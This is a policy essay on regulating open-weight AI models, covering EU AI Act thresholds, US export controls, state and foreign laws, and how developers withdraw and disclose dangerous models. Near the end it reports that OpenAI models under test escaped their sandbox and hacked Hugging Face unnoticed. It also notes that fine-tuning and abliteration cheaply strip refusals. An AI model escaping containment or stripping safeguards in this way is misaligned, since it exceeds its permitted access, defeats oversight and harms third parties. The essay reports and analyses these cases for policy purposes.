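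The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission presumes this when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed that threshold. All five basic duties then apply, whatever the licence. The provider must also test the model adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can contest the classification by arguing that the model is less capable than the amount of training suggests, but not by citing its safeguards. This restriction is clearly right for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

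Training compute is a convenient measure but a rough guide to danger. At a third of the processor's top speed, the 2.1 million H100 hours behind gpt-oss-120b come to:

2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a quarter of the threshold, and the licence is Apache 2.0. Based on that run alone, EU law would have required OpenAI to produce only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, even though the company considered the model's biological abilities worth a worst-case study. The Commission can still place a model below the threshold in the stricter category, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

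Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these duties, then mainly checks whether they follow the code. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions. Meta, then the best-known Western publisher of open weights, declined to sign when the code appeared in 2025.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

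Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The model is general-purpose but falls below the presumption of systemic risk. A software firm then fine-tunes it on about 167 billion tokens, which takes 5 × 10²² operations:

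5 × 10²² / 3 × 10²⁴ ≈ 1.7%

The firm is far below the one-third threshold, so it doesn't become a provider. To exceed the threshold, it would have to use 20 times as much computing power, or more than 3.3 trillion tokens. Even then, its documentation, copyright policy and data summary would only have to cover its own changes and new training data.

The answer can change if the firm neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power went into the original. The guidelines then replace the original's figure with the general-purpose threshold of 10²³, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10²². The firm's 5 × 10²² is above that, so the same fine-tuning would make it a provider. An open-source developer that qualifies for the exemption doesn't have to give the firm the documentation, so a fine-tuner should look for the number of training tokens before starting. It can then estimate the computing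 power from that and the number of weights.

The larger safety problem is that dangerous changes take little compute. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.06% of what the researchers had used to train the model. Abliteration takes even less. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result will therefore almost never become its provider under this test.

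This makes the original developer's assessment more important. The Commission chose a high threshold partly because a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications large enough to meet it will change a model's systemic risk. That implies the developer of a systemic-risk model should anticipate smaller modifications, such as the removal of refusals, and a tampering evaluation is the obvious way to do so. However, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

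### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act but did not change these duties of model providers. It removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice binding on everyone. It also postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028.

One of the postponed rules will suit open-weight models poorly. It requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a plain reading, a company that builds a high-risk system for hospitals on a downloaded open-weight general-purpose model will need an agreement with a developer that doesn't know the company exists.

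The amendment matters most for sexual images. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, the new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A supplier breaks the law if the system's purpose is to produce this material. A supplier of any other system also breaks the law if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification. A user breaks the law only by using a system to produce this material.

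Many of the image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face that AI Forensics examined would have had trouble meeting that test, because a simple instruction was enough to misuse them and very few checked their output. A file of weights alone is harder to classify, because the prohibitions apply to AI systems and a model normally becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as an interface. Under the regulation, what counts as a reasonable correction also depends on how the supplier released its system, for example as open source. A company that runs an app on its own servers therefore has to do more about reported misuse than a developer whose files are already on other people's machines.

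Lawmakers also addressed the difficulty of testing image models for child abuse material. The prohibition allows legitimate testing where national law provides a defence for it, so a platform still has to check each country's law.

### Enforcing the Act against a distant developer

The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards and order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August 2026, three weeks after these powers took effect (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline does not cover gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August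 2025.

The enforcement made public so far concerns American developers of closed models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to use fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much computing power they use. Open weights only partly solve this, because anyone can count a model's weights but not the tokens used to train it.

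The AI Act binds providers wherever they are based (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In practice, a Chinese company that only publishes weights may be able to ignore a fine because, unlike one that sells services in Europe, it has no revenue there to lose. The open-source exemption makes such a company harder to reach, because it doesn't need a representative in Europe if its models are below the systemic-risk threshold.

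A developer can also state clearly that its model is not for the EU market. If a German company then builds the model into a product sold in Europe, the guidelines treat that company as the provider. Regulators can fine it, but it may be unable to summarise training data it has never seen.

### American export controls and published weights

Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. These controls have generally not covered published information, since people abroad can already get it. The Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it introduced controls on the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models with public weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but the broader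 exclusion for published material remained.

A closed model is much easier to control after release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It restored them on 1 July. If Anthropic had published the weights on 11 June, the same order would not have stopped any downloaded copy from running.

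Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes rules issued in November that restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers. Such a rule can slow a foreign developer's next model, because the companies that rent out the machines have to obey it, but it doesn't affect models the developer has already released.

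### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order allows the government to examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that the order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch.

American open-weight models are reportedly exempt for now from the testing framework that the White House described to leading companies on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though open-weight models might face review later if they make a leap in ability. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. These accounts rely on people who have seen an unpublished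 document. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers among the things the public didn't know.

Testing closed models first is defensible if they are the most capable, which they generally are. But once an American open-weight model comes close to them in capability, the exemption seems to apply to the wrong models. The government showed in June that it could get a closed model withdrawn after launch, so testing before launch matters more for an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

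### Restrictions on Chinese models

In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing the firms would not by itself have stopped Americans from downloading their model files, because the Entity List restricts what people may supply to a company, such as chips.

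Other ideas would have reached American users more directly. One was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described sanctions as "on the table", according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The Commerce Department can also bar foreign technology from the American market, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. That ban worked partly because antivirus software is of little use without updates from its maker, which isn't true of a downloaded model.

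By mid-October the government had done none of this, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), which describes a narrower approach that includes bans on government purchases. Some states had acted earlier, including Texas, which barred DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025. A purchaser can enforce such a rule on its own staff without the developer's help.

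Much of the pressure for restrictions came from accusations of distillation. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Distillation isn't in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competitors. Their clearest complaint is therefore breach of contract, though the customers involved may have used false names.

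Even if OpenAI or Anthropic proved its case, a remedy against a model in circulation would be hard to get, because the companies that later download a distilled model have broken no agreement with either lab. Zhou describes technical countermeasures instead. In October, for example, Anthropic stopped customers from editing the conversation history in ways that helped them extract the model's reasoning.

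### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and explain how they assessed catastrophic risks before releasing a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law makes no exception for open weights. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets similar duties.

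Both laws have such high thresholds that they will cover hardly anyone who modifies a model, and a foreign developer with no American business can probably ignore them. They mainly bind large American companies, including any that publish a frontier model.

### China and the United Kingdom

China has the most direct power over the leading open-weight developers, since most of them are Chinese companies. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, is guidance, and the shared rules and warnings that TC260 wants from open-source communities are only recommendations. China's binding rules on generative AI, from 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They apply to a company's chatbot, but it is much less clear that they apply to publishing model weights.

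The United Kingdom has taken a narrower approach. The Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, as the government drafted it, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything, including a model file, that was made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The developer of a general image model commits no offence merely because somebody could misuse it, but a person who fine-tunes it to create such images does, and so does a person in Britain who knowingly keeps the result. This approach deals unusually well with anonymous developers because police can prosecute the person with the file even if nobody finds out who made it.

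| Rule | Whom it can reach if the developer is abroad | Whom it can reach if the maker is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for model providers | Developers with business in Europe, sometimes companies that build on the model | Hardly anyone |
| EU ban on sexual-image systems | App makers with business in Europe, users there | Users in the EU |
| US export controls | Suppliers of chips and computing power | Nobody, unless the maker's suppliers are known |
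| US testing framework | Nobody | Nobody |
| US government purchasing bans | Agencies and their staff | Agencies, if they know which model they run |
| California's frontier law | Large developers with business in the state | Nobody |
| Chinese guidance | Chinese developers, who may decline | Nobody |
| UK image-generator offence | Suppliers and possessors in the UK | Suppliers and possessors in the UK |

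A law against possession suits a file whose only purpose is criminal, but it would be a very poor way to control a general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which many companies and researchers use legitimately.

### The dispute over bans and mandatory testing

Talk of restricting Chinese models prompted more than 230 companies and organisations to issue a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July 2026. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. They concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want targeted legal and commercial remedies for the improper extraction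 of closed models' abilities, without sweeping limits on distillation.

Anthropic, which didn't sign, replied that it had never advocated a ban on open weights. It argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. The proposals it welcomes would exempt less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups.

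The two sides agree on more than their quarrel suggested. They disagree mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic worries particularly about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to organise. The letter's argument is much stronger for software, which people can patch in days or weeks. Both sides have commercial interests at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or tools that people use with open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from a test that is harder for open models to pass.

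Anthropic's proposal leaves open what should happen to a model that fails its test. If the developer may publish it anyway, the test is only a warning. The argument for banning publication is that it is irreversible, as Özcan and colleagues emphasise, and that the people a mistake would harm had no say in it. The developer could still offer the model as a monitored service. An article in Tech Policy Press comes close to this position. It calls a blanket ban on open models a terrible idea, but says every developer should have to reduce its model's foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. A developer that can't do so with the weights public would presumably have to keep them private.

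Such a rule would depend heavily on the quality of the tests. A dangerous model could easily pass a faulty test, as Japan's first results for GLM-5.3 showed. A false alarm could keep a useful model from hospitals and small security teams. I would want the rule to require tests of tampered versions, a second evaluator and a quick appeal before it stopped a release.

Legal writers mostly doubt that a broader ban would work. One article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of downloaders, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Another warns that shutting down American open-weight development would push users worldwide towards Chinese models. A ban on publication could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects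 computer source code, but it is uncertain whether this protection extends to weights, which no human can read.

Mandatory testing avoids some of these problems but still requires a developer that regulators can compel to comply. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. It thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible, because they threaten China too. Such cooperation seems more promising than waiting for China to act first. Lawfare published a piece criticizing the common assumption that the United States must not regulate AI because China won't.

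Without an agreement, American and European regulators can test a Chinese model after its release, as CAISI already does, and place duties on the companies that serve it to customers. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also points policymakers towards firms that provide access to models. Regulators can locate these firms, fine them and order them to stop serving a model. Such duties would not cover anyone who runs the model privately, but they would apply to an abandoned or anonymous model as easily as to one whose developer responds to regulators.

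## Responding when a model in circulation proves dangerous

A developer can withdraw a released model without waiting for a regulator. Microsoft did this twice and Runway once between April 2024 and September 2025, but copies remained available after each withdrawal.

### Three withdrawals

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In an apology quoted by Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic language. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the weights and reposted them on both sites.

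After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, the inference provider OctoAI kept serving the largest version. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* says the company listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", a name that a customer looking for WizardLM-2 might not have recognised. OctoAI also had another company, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 92.93 for an older Mistral chat model still on sale. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a good result, and the test covered insults, threats and similar language rather than help with weapons. Still, Microsoft seems to have withdrawn the model over a missed procedure, without any evidence that it was dangerous.

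In August 2024, Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator nearly two years old. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) described this version as particularly implicated in the production of child sexual abuse material, though it isn't clear that this was why Runway deleted the page. When a user asked for help with the error message at the old address, someone recommended another page with the same content.

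In November 2025 that replacement page on Hugging Face showed 2.36 million downloads, a figure that normally covers the past month. The model's publisher had withdrawn it more than a year earlier, yet the count was nearly four-fifths of the monthly figure for gpt-oss-120b. DeepInfra was still offering the model as a hosted service in September 2025, on its *Stable Diffusion v1-5* page. A user called flishh had another copy online in August 2026, two years after the withdrawal.

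VibeVoice, a Microsoft model that turns text into long speech recordings, is a more recent case. Microsoft released the weights of the large version on 26 August 2025 and deleted them on 4 September. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) explains that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Somebody posted a backup of the code and weights the same day, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for a software package made from that backup. Two days later, the page announced unofficial fine-tuning code.

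A copy of the large version was still on Hugging Face in August 2026. Its model card, copied from the original, includes Microsoft's promise to update the page, which Microsoft can't do. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* describes a quantized version that produced 52 seconds of speech in about nine seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Microsoft had little legal basis for demanding that people take these copies down. It had published VibeVoice under the permissive MIT licence, as the uploader of another collection of copies, *vibevoice-models*, points out. The stricter licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but nobody could check whether they did.

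### How far a model spreads before a withdrawal

A quick withdrawal still reduces the number of people who get the model:

downloads before delisting = downloads per day × (days to find the flaw + days to act)

Casper and colleagues gave a rate of about 100,000 downloads a day for gpt-oss-120b. At that rate, if someone finds a flaw after ten days, the model has already been downloaded about a million times. If confirming the flaw and removing the page takes another five days, the total reaches 1.5 million. Finding the flaw in three days and acting in two would cut the total to 500,000.

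In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a service for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented sexual assault allegations about her. Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) quotes Google's reply that Gemma was not meant for factual questions. In the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the senator fairly objected that the weights were still running in hundreds of applications. She also wrote that "more than 200 million people" had downloaded the model, but that figure almost certainly counts downloads rather than people.

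Download counts can greatly overstate the number of holders. A company with 50 servers that each download the file once a day accounts for 500 downloads in ten days, but it is one holder. If nine in ten of the million downloads of gpt-oss-120b were repeats, there would be 100,000 holders.

Re-uploads, by contrast, make the download count too low, because the original page doesn't count downloads of other people's copies. If 40 copies and quantized versions each get 500 downloads a day, the original page misses 200,000 downloads in ten days, and the copies can still be downloaded after that page is removed. An inference provider also counts as one holder, even if it serves the model to thousands of customers. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so the download count is a poor estimate of how many people are affected. A list of the providers and products that use the model is more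 useful for a response.

### The order of a response

Tse and colleagues write that when a released model turns out to belong in their red zone, the response has to shift to the wider ecosystem, but they don't set out the steps. A workable order would be:

1. **Confirm the flaw.** Identify the exact file by its hash, reproduce the problem, and have a second team repeat the test. Then test the base model and a few rivals. If they have the same flaw, removing one derivative will achieve very little.
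2. **Tell the developer and the major deployers privately.** If the developer is anonymous or doesn't answer, go straight to the hosting platforms and inference providers. A developer can save days here by collecting these contacts before release, as part of an emergency plan.
3. **Publish a warning.** Name the affected files and versions, describe the harm and say what users should do. How much else to include depends on the flaw.
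4. **Delist the model and its known derivatives.** Keep the old address working, with a notice that gives the reason and the hashes. Runway's visitors saw an error and went looking for a copy, whereas a notice would at least have told them why the model had gone. Removing one derivative isn't enough: Stokel-Walker found similar versions of GLM-5.3 still online after Hugging Face had removed one.
5. **Ask inference providers to stop serving it.** Send them the hashes as well as the name, since a provider may list the model under another name, as OctoAI did. A provider that can't switch immediately can add a filter for the harmful use.
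6. **Offer a replacement.** People are more likely to give up a flawed model if they have something at least as good to move to.
7. **Strengthen the likely targets.** If the model can exploit a particular program, help that program's users to patch it. This is the only step that also protects people from those who keep the old file.
8. **Trace and prosecute misuse.** Platforms and providers should preserve their records before they delete anything. Tests of origin can identify the model, but investigators will usually need accounts, payments or seized devices to identify the person.

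Some of these steps can run at the same time, but the private contacts in step 2 should come before the public warning in step 3. OctoAI reported that interest in WizardLM-2 surged after it was withdrawn, and that people copied the model because they presumed it was toxic. Platforms and providers that hear about a dangerous model a day or two before the public can remove it before a similar surge begins.

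VibeVoice illustrates how hard the sixth step is. On 3 December 2025, 90 days after withdrawing the large version, Microsoft released a smaller speech model. According to a copy of its notes on GitHub, this model comes with a fixed set of voices in a processed form, and anyone who wants a different voice has to contact Microsoft. This makes impersonation harder, but the new model produces only around ten minutes of speech, compared with about 45 for the withdrawn one, so even people with legitimate uses, such as podcasters, have a reason to keep the old file.

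### How much to disclose

Software companies have a well-established routine for handling security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company prepares a patch, and both publish the details once the patch is out or a deadline has passed, such as Project Zero's 90 days. The flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, so everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to. Publishing the details may help attackers target people who haven't yet installed the patch, but that group shrinks over time.

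| | Flaw in software | Flaw in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual fix | A patch to the faulty code | A retrained version, which may have new faults |
| How users get the fix | Often automatically | Only by choosing to switch |
| Modified versions | Their makers can often merge in the patch | Their makers have to repeat their own changes on the new version |
| Shared identifier | CVE number | No widely used equivalent |

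The routine for disclosing software flaws works because the people who need to install a patch are the people the flaw endangers. This is also true of some flaws in models. If a medical model recommends a dangerous dose, or a secret phrase makes a model send data to a stranger, the clinics and companies that use the model will want to know. The software routine suits these cases fairly well. Inference providers get a few days' notice, and then everyone gets the full details.

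Withholding details of a flaw until a patch is available doesn't work when the flaw is an ability to harm other people. Suppose a researcher finds a short fine-tuning recipe that makes a model good at designing toxins. The attacker would have to install the fix, and won't. There is no date by which most dangerous copies will be gone, so waiting for a patch can't make the recipe safe to publish. The public warning should state that the problem exists and what protection is available. The recipe itself should go only to the developer, a government testing body and the people who guard the likely targets. If several other models are equally capable, there is little reason to name this one and attract attackers to it.

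Outsiders can't check a warning if its evidence is secret, so a company could exaggerate a danger in a competitor's model. A second tester with access to the full evidence would reduce this risk considerably.

### Where to report a flaw, and who protects the researcher

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can report it in several places, but none is clearly the right one. The developer may have a contact address. Hugging Face lets users file reports on a model's own page, but these can be public. In *Legal issue(s)*, an earlier dispute over Stable Diffusion 1.5, the company asked both sides to respond publicly for transparency. Public responses are reasonable in an ownership dispute, but would be dangerous if they included instructions for making toxins. Incident databases collect harms that have already happened, and NIST found that no central body receives reports.

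The most ambitious attempt to fill this gap is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia and other companies announced on 27 July 2026. Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, reported on SAFE's presentation at the security conference in August. According to the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, SAFE would confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses, promptly inform the parties affected, and turn recurring failures into shared controls. Companies can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt. SAFE is still a proposal, and the Alliance has put it out for comment.

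The exchange's reach may also be limited. Hugging Face, Microsoft and Fireworks AI, an inference provider, are among the Alliance's more than 100 founding partners, so a report could reach several important companies quickly. The Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on that list, although Chinese models make up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). If a flaw were found in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the exchange would need a reliable way to contact a developer outside the Alliance.

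Researchers who test closed models risk losing their accounts, because companies' terms often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. Some researchers have therefore asked companies for a safe harbour, a public promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests in good faith and reports responsibly. Open weights remove much of this problem, because researchers can run the model on their own machines without an account, and MIT-style licences don't restrict testing.

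Testers face other legal risks. A licence that bans writing malware might not make an exception for testing whether the model writes malware. Producing some material is a crime whatever the motive, unless national law provides a defence. In the United States, the Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. But that law concerns access to other people's computers, so the policy offers little protection to someone testing a downloaded model, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. Developers of open-weight models could easily remove most of the doubt by adding a safe harbour to the licence, which would be distributed with the model.

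### Preparing the targets

People threatened by a dangerous model can start preparing before it is in circulation. Open models trail the best closed ones, so when a closed model gains a new hacking ability, defenders have a few months' notice before open models gain it too. That is enough time for a company that installs patches within weeks, but far too little for a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years. Security teams with early access to a new model can use it to look for flaws during this time, as Anthropic's and Z.ai's partners did.

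OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. During internal testing, they escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown exploit to get into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had not directed this and didn't notice for several days. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the OpenAI models and contain the attack.

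The Alliance presents this as the reason for its work. Its members are contributing tools such as digitally signed patches from IBM and Red Hat, a system for verifying the identity of AI agents, and a Microsoft program in which several agents look for bugs and try to prove that the bugs can be exploited. These tools could make many organisations harder to attack, but they all protect software and agents and would do nothing against a biological threat.

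In biology, one of the best-known measures is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Suppliers compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, writing in Transformer, call for more rigorous screening and want the agencies responsible for such controls to share information with AI safety institutes.

Screening can make up for a great deal of progress in models. Take the invented project with ten steps, all of which have to succeed. With a model that gives a novice a 90% chance at each step, the chance of completing the project was 34.9%. If screening cuts the chance of obtaining the DNA from 90% to 10%, the result is

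0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 3.9%

This is close to the 2.8% at the start of the example, before the first four releases. Real screening may be much less effective, since a buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen, split an order between several companies or disguise the sequence. But screening works against users of every model, including models whose weights are already public.

### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

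Microsoft and the other signatories of the July letter argue that open weights strengthen defenders. NVIDIA adds that keeping weights closed doesn't prevent determined attackers from getting powerful AI. The Hugging Face break-in seems to support both points, since closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped stop it.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence than it looks. Hugging Face needed GLM-5.2 because closed models' filters had blocked its requests, but a closed developer could give vetted security teams a version without those filters. Hugging Face might still not have got access in time if it had needed to apply first, and it would have had to send details of its compromised systems to an outsider.

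Anthropic replied that broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and gave biology as its main example. It cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines, to show how slow a defence can be. A vaccine has to be trialled, manufactured and then given to people one at a time while the virus spreads.

Software also has far more defenders than biology. Anyone who runs a server has to defend it, and no developer could vet all of those people, so open weights reach defenders whom early access programmes miss. In biology, a developer could plausibly vet most vaccine makers and public health laboratories and give them a hosted model. If it withheld the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities, defenders would lose relatively little, although laboratories with confidential data or poor connections would still lose something.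 On present evidence, the letter's claim is therefore fairly convincing for software, provided that people install the patches, and unconvincing for biology.

The pre-release tests that Anthropic wants could establish whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus. The comparison also depends on how fast a country could detect an outbreak and vaccinate its population, which no test of a model can measure.
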